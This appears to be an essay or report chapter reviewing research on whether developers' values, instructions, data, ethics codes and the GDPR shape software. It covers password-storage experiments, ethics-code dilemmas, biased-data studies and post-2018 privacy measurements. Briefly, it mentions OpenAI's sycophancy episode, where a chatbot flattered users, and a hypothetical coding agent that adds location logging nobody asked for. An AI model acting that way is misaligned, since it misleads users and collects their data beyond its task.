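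A popular rule in software design is that five testers will find about 85% of a product's usability problems. It comes from work by Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer in the early 1990s, and assumes that an average tester encounters 31% of the problems. The rule is reasonable for a problem like a badly placed button, but if a fault affects 2% of users, a random group of five testers has less than a 10% chance of including anyone affected.

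### Bringing in other people's experience

The cheapest remedy is to have developers imagine a specific person who differs from them. GenderMag, a method that Margaret Burnett and colleagues published in 2016, does this with personas, which are fictional users based on research. The personas differ in why they use technology, how they gather information, how confident they are with computers, how they feel about risk and how they prefer to learn. One of them, Abi, has little confidence with unfamiliar software and would rather follow a clear process than experiment. The team goes through a task step by step, asking whether Abi would know what to do and whether she could tell afterwards that it had worked.

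Teams at three large American technology organisations tried GenderMag on their own software and identified gender-inclusiveness problems in 25% of the features they examined. This count relies on the teams' own judgment of what would trouble Abi. Mihaela Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2019) changed a commercial product to fix problems found with GenderMag, then compared how well people used the old and new versions. Both women and men succeeded more often with the new version, and the gap between them disappeared. This is stronger evidence than most studies of empathy provide, because the researchers measured the effect on users.

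A persona contains only what its creators put into it. Using Abi could help a team see that the transcription app's consent screen is confusing, but it would not alert them that a former partner might read the location log. Recruited testers can supply facts that nobody on the team knows, but they are expensive, and those who volunteer may be unrepresentative. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI proposed an additional test phase for users interested in giving direct feedback. Those users may not include the people most likely to depend on a chatbot for emotional support. OpenAI acknowledged that the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

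Users can also investigate a product on their own initiative. In 2020, people on Twitter noticed that its automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces over Black ones, and posted pictures to test it. Twitter had checked the system for racial and gender bias before release and found no evidence of either. After the complaints, its researchers measured a 4% difference in favour of white people and an 8% difference in favour of women, and in 2021 the company began phasing out automatic cropping. User audits draw on more varied experience than any team has, but they usually begin after the product has reached the people it may harm.

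Researchers have tried to make user audits more systematic. Michelle Lam and colleagues (2022) built a tool that uses a person's ratings of some online comments to predict how they would rate many more, then shows where those predictions differ from the output of a company's moderation system. Seventeen people without technical expertise used it to examine Perspective, a Google system that scores comments for toxicity. They found problems that experts had already reported and some that had received less attention, such as how Perspective handled slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed.

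Companies now consult users more than they used to. Deng and colleagues found little evidence of such consultation in research before 2022, whereas several later studies describe users taking part in testing, audits and red teaming. Some teams collect users' accounts of their experiences with AI, or use customer service complaints in formal audits. But most of this involvement is indirect, through employees such as user experience researchers, and it usually comes after the team has decided on the main features. At that point, users can help reword an app's notice about location data, for example, but probably can't question why the app collects it.

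The delay has practical causes. Companies struggle to recruit people from marginalised groups, partly because of restrictions on collecting demographic data. These restrictions are meant to protect such people, but they can also make it harder to find the six testers with the accent. Customer service channels bring in complaints, but their designers seldom had fairness or safety in mind. Deng and colleagues also report that company leaders are often reluctant to show experimental features to outsiders without clear procedures for managing the risks, even though unfinished features are the easiest to change.

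## Controlled experiments on developers' decisions

If a developer says in an interview that she protects users' data, researchers can test this in an experiment by asking her to write a program that stores such data and then reading the code. They can also add a sentence to the instructions of randomly chosen participants and see whether it changes the code they write.

Experiments with developers have rarely included a separate measure of participants' values, so they are better evidence about the other influences on a decision.

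### An ethics code and 11 dilemmas

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, intends its code of ethics to be a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it works as one in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The participants were 63 software engineering students, who received extra course credit, and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. They imagined starting work as a lead developer at a fictional company. About half read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. All participants then considered 11 dilemmas, most adapted from questions developers had posted online, and for each chose one of two actions or said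 they were unsure.

The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 dilemmas. In one, participants could download data to a personal drive and continue working at home, or stay late at the office. About 84% of the professionals chose to stay late, with or without the code.

A code can't improve decisions much when nearly everyone already makes the safer choice. Other dilemmas divided people more evenly, but the groups were too small to reveal a modest effect. In a dilemma about collecting users' data, 59% of the professionals who saw the code chose the second option, compared with 46% of those who didn't. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about −6 to +32 percentage points, so the code may have had no effect or may have changed the decisions of a fifth of developers.

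Both groups had also read the sentence about strong ethical standards, which may have influenced people as much as the code did. A company description that never mentioned ethics would have made a sharper comparison. Gogoll and colleagues suggest that codes may also fail because they are too general to settle a particular case. Most endorse privacy and transparency, but a developer deciding how much data to collect can pick whichever value supports what she already wanted to do. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) cites the experiment to argue that the AI industry needs regulation as well as guidelines. Regulation may well work better, but McNamara and colleagues did not test a legal rule.

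Their result also leaves open how strongly personal values affect decisions. Among the 56 professionals who did not see the code, 22 chose one option in the dilemma about users' data, 26 chose the other and eight were unsure. Their values may explain the split, but so could their experience or how they imagined the details. McNamara and colleagues asked whether ethical behaviour is important for success in an organisation, and 159 of the 168 participants said it definitely or probably was. This doesn't show what they valued, because someone with no scruples could believe the same thing.

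One dilemma in McNamara and colleagues' study resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly when it detected an official test. The published counts imply that 12 of the 63 students and 42 of the 105 professionals would have written such software. None of the 19 students who later mentioned the scandal would have written the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues think it may help to show developers how their decisions resemble notorious cases. But students were not randomly assigned to know about the scandal. Those who follow news of corporate misconduct may already care more about it, and those who knew about Volkswagen may have recognised which answer would look bad.

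### Storing passwords without being asked

A dilemma on a questionnaire measures only what people intend to do. Password storage allows a stricter test because researchers can inspect the finished program. A program should never store passwords as readable text, since anyone who steals the database could then log in as the users. It should instead store a hash, the output of a calculation that is impractical to reverse. A good program first adds a different random value, called a salt, to each password so that identical passwords have different hashes. It also uses a deliberately slow calculation to hinder anyone who tries millions of guesses.

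Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues studied 20 computer science students in a laboratory for *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), then added another 20 for *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*. The students wrote the registration function for a university social network. The researchers told half of them to store passwords securely and told the others that the study was about how easy some programming tools were to use. Of the 20 students without the security instruction, two tried to store passwords securely and neither succeeded. Of the 20 with it, 14 tried and 12 achieved some level of security.

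Fifteen of the 28 students who failed to store passwords securely said they would have done so for a real employer. To test this claim, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues posed as a start-up that had lost its only developer (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, 2019). They hired 43 freelancers, who had eight years' programming experience on average, to finish the registration page of a site for sharing sports photos. The researchers revealed the study only after the freelancers had delivered the code and been paid. They excluded one freelancer from the comparison because he had suspected a study. In their first submissions, 13 of the 21 freelancers told to store passwords securely did so, compared with four of the 21 who were not told.

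Many of these freelancers regarded security as the client's decision. When the researchers asked one of them to protect the passwords, he replied, "I cannot find it in requirements". Another asked whether he should store the passwords securely, but delivered a version that stored them in readable form before getting an answer. When the researchers asked for protection after delivery, half of the freelancers added some form of it within about three hours, although one wanted an extra €20.

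One of the four freelancers who protected the passwords unasked explained that "nobody wants to put his passwords under exposure". The engineer who is always his own first user reasons the same way, and here that reasoning led to one of the safest programs in the study. But most of the other freelancers presumably wouldn't want their own passwords exposed either. They either didn't connect that to the users' passwords or didn't think it was their job to act on it.

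Willing developers also failed because they lacked knowledge. Eight of the 21 freelancers given the instruction still delivered an unsafe first version. In total, eight freelancers used Base64, which only rewrites text in a different set of characters, so anybody can reverse it. One of them thought it was "very tough to decrypt", and a developer who believes this can feel they have acted responsibly without protecting anyone.

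The questionnaire at the end allows a rare comparison between what developers say about themselves and what they do. Thirty freelancers reported that they store passwords securely even when nobody tells them to, but 14 of them had submitted an insecure first version days earlier. Those 14 would have been counted as careful developers in a survey alone. Naiakshina and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to social desirability bias, though some of the 14 may have sincerely believed that their method was secure.

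The researchers offered some freelancers €100 and others €200. Six of the 20 who were paid €100 delivered a secure first version, compared with 11 of the 22 who were paid €200, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pay did affect who took the job. When the description asked for secure storage, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted €100 and 14 of 20 accepted €200. Some of those who declined may have known that secure storage would take longer to build.

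Naiakshina's doctoral thesis, *Don't Blame Developers!* (2020), compares the students and freelancers with 36 company developers, who knew they were taking part in research. The company developers submitted more secure solutions than the students and chose stronger settings than either of the other groups, but the instruction still made a significant difference to them.

Students and company developers who used a framework with built-in support for password storage protected passwords better than those who had to add the protection themselves. Every student who succeeded had copied code from elsewhere. A safe default in a popular framework or tutorial can therefore protect users even when developers never thought about those users.

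Knowing they were in a study does not seem to explain the developers' results. In *Replication*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020) repeated the freelancer experiment but advertised it openly as research, and found no large difference from the original. In *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*, Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022) describe an experiment in which 44 freelancers reviewed someone else's insecure code instead of writing their own, and prompting had a similar effect. Milder interventions have less effect. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), half of 138 developers first wrote down how their password code should behave, which improved its security only slightly.

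### The wording of a choice

Developers often make decisions about privacy on a settings page that another company designed. For instance, an advertising network asks the developer of a free app whether to show personalised ads, which use data about each user, or non-personalised ones. In *Deciding on Personalized Ads* (2021), Mohammad Tahaei, Alisa Frik and Kami Vaniea tested how the wording of the options affects this choice. In an online survey, they asked 400 people with experience of developing mobile apps to choose, and described the options differently to each of six groups.

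One version spelled out the consequences for users' privacy. Participants who saw it had about 11 times the odds of choosing non-personalised ads as the control group, which saw no information about privacy. If 30% of a control group chose non-personalised ads, for example, odds 11 times as high would mean that about 83% of the other group did.

The researchers assigned the wording at random, so the groups presumably cared about privacy equally. Their values were still relevant, because participants gave users' privacy as one of their main reasons for choosing, along with revenue and the relevance of the ads, and someone indifferent to privacy would have had little reason to respond to a sentence about it. The wording probably drew attention to a concern that many of them already had. In Rest's model, noticing such a concern is a matter of moral sensitivity.

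It may also have hinted at the answer the researchers hoped for, and participants lost nothing by giving that answer. A developer who depends on advertising could lose income by making the same choice. The experiment is evidence that an advertising network can steer developers, but it is weaker evidence that better wording would change what they do when money is at stake.

### Biased programmers or biased data

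If a hiring system underestimates women, the cause could be the people who built it or the data they used. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment designed to separate these causes. About 400 machine learning engineers each built a model to predict people's mathematical ability from the kind of information found on a job application. Most of the engineers were doing the task as a graded assignment in a machine learning bootcamp at a research university, and 60 were more experienced freelancers. The data came from an international OECD survey that had tested adults' skills, so the researchers knew how people had actually scored.

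The engineers worked under one of four conditions:

- **Biased data:** training data that did not represent the population properly, as often happens in practice.
- **Representative data:** training data without this fault.
- **Reminder:** the biased data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- **Reminder and guidance:** the biased data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for unrepresentative samples.

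Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) had preregistered this design, also under the title *Biased Programmers?* They planned for the biased sample to be biased against women, and they planned to vary the pass mark and the amount of extra credit between students to measure the effect of incentives.

Each engineer's model then made predictions for 20,000 people who were not in the training data. The researchers compared these predictions with the people's real test results. They also tested whether changing only an applicant's recorded gender changed the prediction.

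Most of the bias came from the data. Engineers with representative data built less biased models, and about a third of this benefit came from working harder. They spent more hours on the task and responded more to incentives, probably because extra effort achieves more when the data are good. This makes the effects of people and data harder to separate, since an engineer may look careless because the data are poor.

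Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers with low scores on an implicit association test wrote less biased code. The test uses response speed to estimate how strongly people associate men with careers. However, men's prediction errors tended to resemble other men's. Averaging the predictions of a man and a woman therefore improved accuracy more than averaging those of two men, so a mixed team can be useful even if none of its members is fairer than anyone else.

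The reminder made the models more accurate, mainly by making their errors less scattered. It did little to reduce bias, meaning errors that consistently go in one direction, such as scores that are always too low for women. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most did not follow its advice, and their models were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. A conscientious engineer who wants to treat women fairly probably needs better data or a usable method most.

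The experiment is weaker evidence about values. An implicit association test measures a mental association, and its scores predict behaviour only weakly. A person can associate men with careers and still believe strongly in fairness. The researchers also graded predictions on a representative population, so an engineer who cared only about the grade had as much reason to correct the bias as one who cared about women. In a company, a team may never test its model on a representative group, and a biased model may do well on the measures management uses. An engineer's personal commitment to fairness could matter more there if nobody else has a reason to look for bias.

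### Documentation and required procedures

Engineers may not know that their data are biased. In *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021), Karen Boyd gave 23 participants a deliberately problematic dataset and a problem to solve with it. Eleven of them also received a datasheet, a document that explains where a dataset came from, whom it covers and what it is suitable for. All 23 participants said what they were thinking while they worked.

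Participants in both groups recognised ethical concerns in the data, but those with the datasheet mentioned them earlier and more often. Early objections are easier to act on because the team has not yet built a model around the data. However, Boyd's sample was small, and engineers who think aloud for a researcher may be more reflective than usual. Mentioning a problem is also only the first of Rest's steps. An engineer at a company might still use the dataset because no other is available.

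A company can go further and require its developers to consider ethics. In *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, Vakkuri and Kemell (2019) studied five teams of four or five students at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland. Each team spent ten weeks designing a prototype of a futuristic product and had to use RESOLVEDD, a nine-step procedure from business ethics for describing a moral problem, comparing solutions and justifying a decision. The researchers interviewed the teams after the course. The study had no comparison group, so it is a case study, not a controlled experiment.

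The students disliked the procedure. They cared more about finishing on time, making a useful product and beating the other teams, and one team complained that "there was nothing to gain from it". Another team found that ordinary conversations about ethics helped more, and then forced its conclusions into the required format. They all still discussed ethical problems and recorded their reasons. One team worried about misuse of the vehicle it was designing and decided that the vehicle should recognise its owner biometrically, so that nobody else could drive it.

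Vakkuri and Kemell conclude that the requirement increased the students' sense of responsibility while it lasted, but that their commitment ended when the requirement did. None of the teams developed its own reason to keep using RESOLVEDD. This resembles a failure of internalisation, in which people obey a rule without coming to endorse it. It is not crowding out, because the students did not seem to have much motivation that the requirement could weaken.

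The evidence for both conclusions is limited. No teams did the same project without RESOLVEDD, so we cannot tell how much the students would have discussed anyway. The researchers also did not follow the students into later projects, where some might have asked again who could misuse a product without thinking of this as using RESOLVEDD. The students' complaints are fairly credible because they were criticising a method the researchers had taught them.

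### Programming with AI assistants

Unlike the experiments above, one by Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford (2023) involved AI that writes code. They gave 47 people security-related programming tasks and let some of them use an assistant based on an early OpenAI model. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code overall and were more likely to believe that it was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more effort into their prompts produced fewer security faults. Current models are far more capable, so these faults may not recur, but developers may remain overconfident because they have less idea of what could be wrong with code they did not write.

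METR found a similar gap between belief and performance in a 2025 experiment on speed. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI tools for each task. Afterwards the developers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but tasks had taken 19% longer with the tools. The tools have improved a great deal since then. The experiment matters for research on values because skilled people misjudged an influence on their own work even after working both with and without it. Developers would find it even harder to judge whether their values shape their code, since they have never worked without those values.

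Researchers could study values in this new setting with a task like the one in the transcription app. They might ask developers to add a feature using a coding agent whose draft also logs users' locations. Only some developers would see a note from the agent about the logging. The researchers would then count how many developers removed the logging and check whether those who had earlier shown more concern for privacy were more likely to remove it.

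### How instructions compare with values

The studies with people who write software differ in how much they reveal about values.

| Study | What the researchers introduced | What happened | Closest thing to a measure of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNamara and colleagues | An ethics code | No detectable change in intentions | A question about whether ethical behaviour helps an organisation's members succeed |
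| Naiakshina and colleagues | An instruction to store passwords securely | 13 of 21 did so, compared with 4 of 21 | Freelancers' later statements about their habits |
| Tahaei and colleagues | Wording about users' privacy | 11 times the odds of choosing non-personalised ads | Reasons participants gave for their choice |
| Cowgill and colleagues | Better data, reminders, guidance and incentives | Better data reduced bias most | An implicit association test |
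| Boyd | A datasheet | Earlier and more frequent mention of ethical issues | Comments during the task |
| Vakkuri and Kemell | A required ethics procedure | More discussion and documentation | Group interviews after the course |

None of the measures in the last column shows what people valued before they began the task. Concrete changes at the moment of decision, such as a specific instruction, a visible consequence or a better dataset, had larger effects than general statements about ethics. But the tasks differ too much to rank the effects, and an effect on the odds of clicking an option is not comparable with an effect on the quality of a program.

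The password experiments suggest a rough upper limit on how often values alone lead developers to protect users' passwords. Without the instruction to do so, four of 21 freelancers and none of 20 students protected them. Values were therefore sufficient for at most about a fifth of the freelancers, and training or habit may explain some of those four. Adding the instruction, a single line in the task description, raised the share by 43 percentage points. The developers in this task had little contact with the client and none with the users, so the limit might be higher in a team that works on one product for years.

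Researchers would need more participants to measure the effect of values directly. Suppose they scored developers' concern for users some weeks before the task, and the true correlation between this score and the security of the code was 0.2. They would need about 194 developers for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 42, the number in the freelancer comparison, they would usually miss any correlation below about 0.3.

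Even a large study of this kind could underestimate the influence of values if it looked only at the people who write the code. In the experiments, the researchers decided whether to ask for secure passwords. In a company, a client, product manager or senior engineer makes that decision, and it may depend on whether that person cares about users. A manager who adds one sentence to the requirements could protect more people than several conscientious developers who wait to be asked.

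## The GDPR and practitioners' own motives

Requirements to protect users can also come from outside the company. The GDPR imposes several on any product that handles personal data about people in the EU, whether or not its developers care about privacy. The changes since it took effect in 2018 therefore show what a law can achieve regardless of developers' motives. Its effect on those motives is harder to establish.

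### The duties that reach a developer's desk

Data minimisation, one of the GDPR's basic principles in Article 5, requires personal data to be "limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. A company therefore has to name a purpose first and then show that it needs each item of data for that purpose. The manager wants the transcription app to log users' locations because the data might turn out to be useful, but possible future usefulness does not count as a purpose.

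Article 9 prohibits the use of especially sensitive data unless one of ten exceptions applies, such as the person's explicit consent. These "special categories" include ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. Developers can collect such data without meaning to. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the prohibition extends to data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, so it may cover a log of weekly visits to a mosque or a cancer clinic.

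Article 25 requires data protection by design from the moment a company decides how a system will work. By default, the system may use only the data needed for each purpose. An optional location feature, for example, should be off until the user turns it on. How much a company must do depends on the risk, the cost and the available technology, which leaves much to the judgment of the people who build the system.

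Under Article 35, a company must carry out an impact assessment before beginning any processing likely to put people at high risk. It has to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, assess the risks to those people and say how it will reduce them. If a high risk would remain, the company must consult the national authority before going ahead.

Some companies must also appoint a data protection officer, who advises on the law and monitors compliance. Under Article 38, the company may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it, and the officer reports directly to top management. However, the officer cannot veto a product, and Article 38 does not protect a developer who raises the same concerns as the officer.

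As of December 2026, all five articles still apply unamended, but changes to some of them are under negotiation. The European Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Commission Proposes Significant Changes to EU Digital Rules* (Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, 2025) describes the package's aim as reducing the burden of EU digital law.

| Article | Subject | Change in the Commission's proposal |
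|---|---|---|
| 5 | Data minimisation | None to minimisation, but easier reuse of data for research |
| 9 | Special categories | New exceptions for AI and for some biometric identity checks |
| 25 | Data protection by design | None |
| 35 | Impact assessments | EU-wide lists of what needs an assessment, and a common template |
| 38 | Independence of data protection officers | None |

*A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), a study for the European Parliament, distinguishes administrative simplification from more substantive changes. A common template for impact assessments is mostly administrative, whereas a new exception to Article 9 alters what a company may do. The Commission's exception for AI is meant for sensitive data that enters a training set despite efforts to keep it out. Developers would have to remove any such data they found. If that took disproportionate effort,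 they would instead have to stop the data from affecting or appearing in the system's outputs. More would then depend on developers, who would have to decide how hard to look and how much effort is disproportionate.

The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports that this position would also allow the use of sensitive data for training AI, with additional safeguards. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) criticises the member states for making data easier to use, often at the expense of privacy. Final negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has a position too. For its *Ranking* (2026), the privacy campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments proposed by members of the Parliament. The Parliament's talks have since paused because of divisions in its largest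 party group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article by Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business federation that supports the simplification.

### What changed after May 2018

Researchers can study the GDPR's effects without asking anyone about their motives, by comparing software from before and after the law took effect. In *Before and after GDPR* (2021), Konrad Kollnig and colleagues looked for trackers, which are pieces of code that send data about users to other companies, such as advertising networks. They analysed nearly two million Android apps from the UK Google Play store, some collected in 2017 and others in 2020. They found only limited change in the presence of trackers, and a few large companies still dominated tracking.

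This comparison has no control group of apps unaffected by the law. Tracking might have grown without the GDPR, so a flat trend could hide a real effect. An app may also contain a tracker that the developer has switched off for users who refuse consent. But in a second study from 2021, *A Fait Accompli?*, Kollnig and colleagues ran 1,297 apps and found that about seven in ten contacted tracking companies as soon as they opened, before the user could agree or refuse. Weak enforcement is therefore a more plausible explanation for the flat trend than careful compliance that the first study failed to detect.

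For *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (2019), Martin Degeling and colleagues monitored more than 6,500 popular websites across the EU. Between January and May 2018, the share with a cookie notice rose by 16 percentage points to 62%, but tracking changed little. For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined the most common consent tools on popular UK sites and found that only 11.8% of the designs met the minimum requirements the researchers had derived from European law.

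Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found a sharper but mostly temporary effect. For *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), they followed more than 27,000 websites and recorded which outside technology companies each site used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, sites used 15% fewer of these companies for visitors from the EU. Developers' values are unlikely to have changed in a week, so the law is a much likelier explanation. By the end of 2018 the overall reduction had disappeared, although it persisted for advertising companies, which regulators were watching most closely. Many sites may have acted out of caution and relaxed when few penalties followed. Or the outside companies may have changed their products and contracts so that sites could lawfully use them again.

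The best evidence that companies kept less data comes from *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024) by Mert Demirer and colleagues, who used records from a large cloud computing provider. Compared with similar American firms, European firms reduced the data they stored by 26% and their processing by 15%. A worldwide trend is unlikely to explain this, since it would have affected the American firms too, but some firms could have moved data to another provider or to their own computers. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data. As long as keeping old records stays expensive, a company that deletes them to save money protects people as well as one that deletes them out of respect for privacy.

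Privacy can improve by less than a drop in data collection suggests. In *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (2023), Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz found that after the GDPR, an intermediary that collected data from online travel websites could see 12.5% fewer consumers but could track the rest for longer. This is probably because people who cared about privacy had previously deleted their cookies, which made each of them look like a series of new visitors, and could now refuse tracking altogether. Some of the consumers who disappeared from the data had therefore already been protecting themselves.

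Some developers responded by withdrawing their apps. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), and estimate that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave Google's store. The number of new apps fell by half. Compliance may have cost some developers more than their apps earned, while others may have depended on selling data. Google also removes apps for its own reasons, which makes the law's effect harder to isolate. The removals may have protected users from some intrusive apps, but a conscientious developer working alone could also have withdrawn a harmless app because she could not afford legal advice.

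### How practitioners experience the law

Interviews suggest that formal requirements determine which ethical concerns developers spend any time on. For *Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019), Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson interviewed eight people in Finland who were developing three healthcare prototypes. Only one project had a formal requirement for transparency, meaning that people could inspect how the system worked, and only that team pursued it. Developers of a speech-based diagnostic tool recognised that transparency might matter but built their system partly from other companies' components without knowing how these worked. The requirement may not fully explain the difference, because the team that had it also had the mathematical knowledge to understand its own algorithms.

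All three teams took the security of personal data seriously, as the law and company procedures required, but none had discussed how its system might affect the people it was for. The researchers suggest that developers could approach their responsibility for these effects by asking whether they would be happy to use the system themselves. No law or manager had required these teams to ask that question, and the developers' own concerns about society remained separate from their work.

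A requirement can also make people feel less need to think about ethics. For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies. All six considered ethics useful but said their AI development practices did not take it into account. A development lead at a small healthcare company said the rules in his field were so clear that "we consequently think about these things [ethics] even less".

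The rest of the interview is evidence against reading this as crowding out, in which a rule weakens internal motivation. The development lead took a more personal view of responsibility than the other respondents because he felt directly responsible for some users' well-being. Regulation had also led him to spend time understanding the system's training data. He may have cared about patients as much as before and only stopped deliberating about questions the law had settled. That would be a sensible use of his attention if the law had settled the right questions.

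For *I Don't Know If We're Doing Good* (2024), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners who develop AI for consumers. The practitioners' privacy work mainly followed regulations and company policies, and they had little motivation to do more than the minimum. Few knew about the privacy risks that AI specifically creates. For example, a model may repeat something it learned from a user's recordings even after the team has deleted them from its database at the user's request.

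Even practitioners who want to comply may not know how. For a 2024 study, Stefan Horstmann and colleagues interviewed software developers and privacy experts. Its title quotes a complaint about privacy rules: *Those things are written by lawyers, and programmers are reading that*. A lawyer may tell a developer to collect only what is necessary, but the developer needs to know which fields to remove from a database. In a 2025 experiment, Horstmann and colleagues gave 30 professional developers three programming tasks that involved personal data. Most of the solutions did not comply with the GDPR, and telling developers to consider privacy or giving them access to an expert helped only slightly. In the password experiments, by contrast, a single instruction made a large difference. Secure password storage is a well-defined technique, whereas data minimisation requires a new judgment for each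 product.

The GDPR has at least made practitioners aware of privacy. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners in Europe were consistently more aware of responsible AI than those elsewhere, and often attributed their knowledge of privacy and security to the GDPR. In studies from before 2022, practitioners who raised any ethical concern usually mentioned privacy, but tended to connect it with software in general rather than with AI.

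The GDPR also gives ethics advocates leverage with their managers, because they can cite regulatory risk. According to Deng and colleagues, even a law that has not yet taken effect can lead a company to invest in responsible AI. An advocate who wants two engineers to spend a month on a deletion tool may be acting entirely from conscience, but her manager needs a reason that his own superiors will accept, and the law gives him one. She identifies the problem and keeps pressing for a solution, while the law makes it risky to ignore her. However, citing the law can also make concerns that no law covers look optional.

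Some practitioners would like more regulation. Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, surveyed 99 people in 20 countries before the EU adopted its AI Act. Nearly 70% agreed that the absence of legal frameworks was an obstacle to ethical AI, although more (82%) named a lack of ethical knowledge. Legal practitioners, the largest group in the sample at 29%, may be more likely than engineers to see a missing law as the problem.

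### Does compliance replace judgment?

Legal scholars disagree about whether laws like the GDPR strengthen people inside companies who care about privacy. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan are optimistic under certain conditions. For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), they interviewed corporate privacy officers in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the UK. Those in the United States and Germany tended to have more power and take part in business decisions earlier, even though the two countries had very different laws.

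Bamberger and Mulligan argue that when the law imposes a broad duty and an active regulator enforces it, a company can't know in advance exactly what will satisfy the regulator. It needs someone who can interpret the duty and anticipate the public's reaction, so that person gains authority, staff and access to senior managers. Under detailed rules, the company can hand the work to someone who fills in the forms. Their research predates the GDPR, but Article 25 imposes a broad duty of this kind, and Article 38 protects a specialist who can interpret it.

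Ari Waldman thinks vague duties have the opposite effect. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) and *Industry Unbound* (2021), he argues that such duties let companies decide what counts as compliance. Lawyers and consultants turn the duties into policies, checklists and audits meant mainly to protect the company from liability. Regulators and courts may then accept these documents as proof of compliance, and employees come to think that privacy means completing them. The sociologist Lauren Edelman had earlier described a similar process in American companies' response to laws against discrimination at work.

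The two sides also interviewed different people. Bamberger and Mulligan focused on privacy leaders, who are well placed to describe a company's strategy but have some reason to overestimate their own influence. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Waldman interviewed engineers, designers and others who build products, and found that the privacy officers' ambitions often had not reached them. Both accounts could therefore be accurate, even about the same company.

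More recent interviews mostly support Waldman. For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose companies used AI in their core business. Participants said companies tended to do the legal minimum. Staff bonuses often depended on goals such as obtaining a compliance certificate, which gave employees a financial reason to make their systems pass. Some external auditors discussed their findings with the company before writing the official report. Testing for bias was usually informal and depended on whether someone took a personal interest in it.

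Seven participants thought that fines, or orders to stop an activity, were at least somewhat helpful, but five of them also worried that fines were too low or not effective enough. Three mentioned councils or committees that brought departments together to oversee AI, which is closer to what Bamberger and Mulligan would expect. McCormack and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks and did not include machine learning engineers. Much of what participants said was about security certificates and AI governance, so it is only indirect evidence about the GDPR.

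The before-and-after measurements don't settle the dispute either. The spread of defective cookie notices fits Waldman's account well, but companies also cut the data they stored by 26%, which is more than paperwork. They could have done so because a strong privacy officer insisted or because data had become more expensive.

Researchers would have better evidence if they could compare companies' impact assessments with the history of their code. They could then check whether each assessment began before the design was fixed, whether it changed what data the product collected, and whether the change lasted. They would also need to know what the product was like before the assessment, because conscientious staff may produce both better assessments and better software.

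A national authority could go further by running an experiment. It could give some randomly chosen companies a detailed checklist, require others to justify their designs to an inspector, and measure what data their apps sent a year later. If Bamberger and Mulligan are right, the second group should send less data. If both groups produced more paperwork but sent as much data as before, that would support Waldman. To test whether compliance had replaced judgment, researchers could also show developers a problem not covered by any template, such as a violent partner reading a user's location log. If Waldman is right, developers who had worked with the checklist would be less likely to notice it.

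### When the law permits what conscience rejects

Suppose the transcription company turns the location log into an optional feature that shows users where each meeting took place. The feature is off by default and asks for clear consent, and a company lawyer concludes that it is lawful. The developer still thinks it is wrong, because a violent partner who knew a user's password could see where that user had been.

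She should first check whether the law permits the feature. Impact assessments are supposed to consider risks to people, not just to the company, and the lawyer may never have thought about domestic abuse. If the assessment omits this risk, she can ask the company to add it and can propose a specific remedy, such as deleting locations after a week or requiring a second password to see them. An organisation that supports victims of abuse could tell the team whether either would help.

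The company may consider all this and still go ahead. She can then put her objection in writing, ask to work on something else or resign. The case for refusing is stronger when the likely harm is more serious and harder for users to avoid. But she should not secretly build the feature badly. Some users will want it, perhaps to claim travel expenses, and her colleagues cannot correct her if she has misjudged the risk and told nobody.

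### When the law and conscience agree but the deadline does not

The conflict is different if the company plans to release the app on Friday, but nobody has finished the impact assessment or the tool that deletes users' recordings. The developer thinks users deserve both, and the GDPR requires an assessment and gives people a right to erasure. Her manager wants to keep the release date and finish both next quarter.

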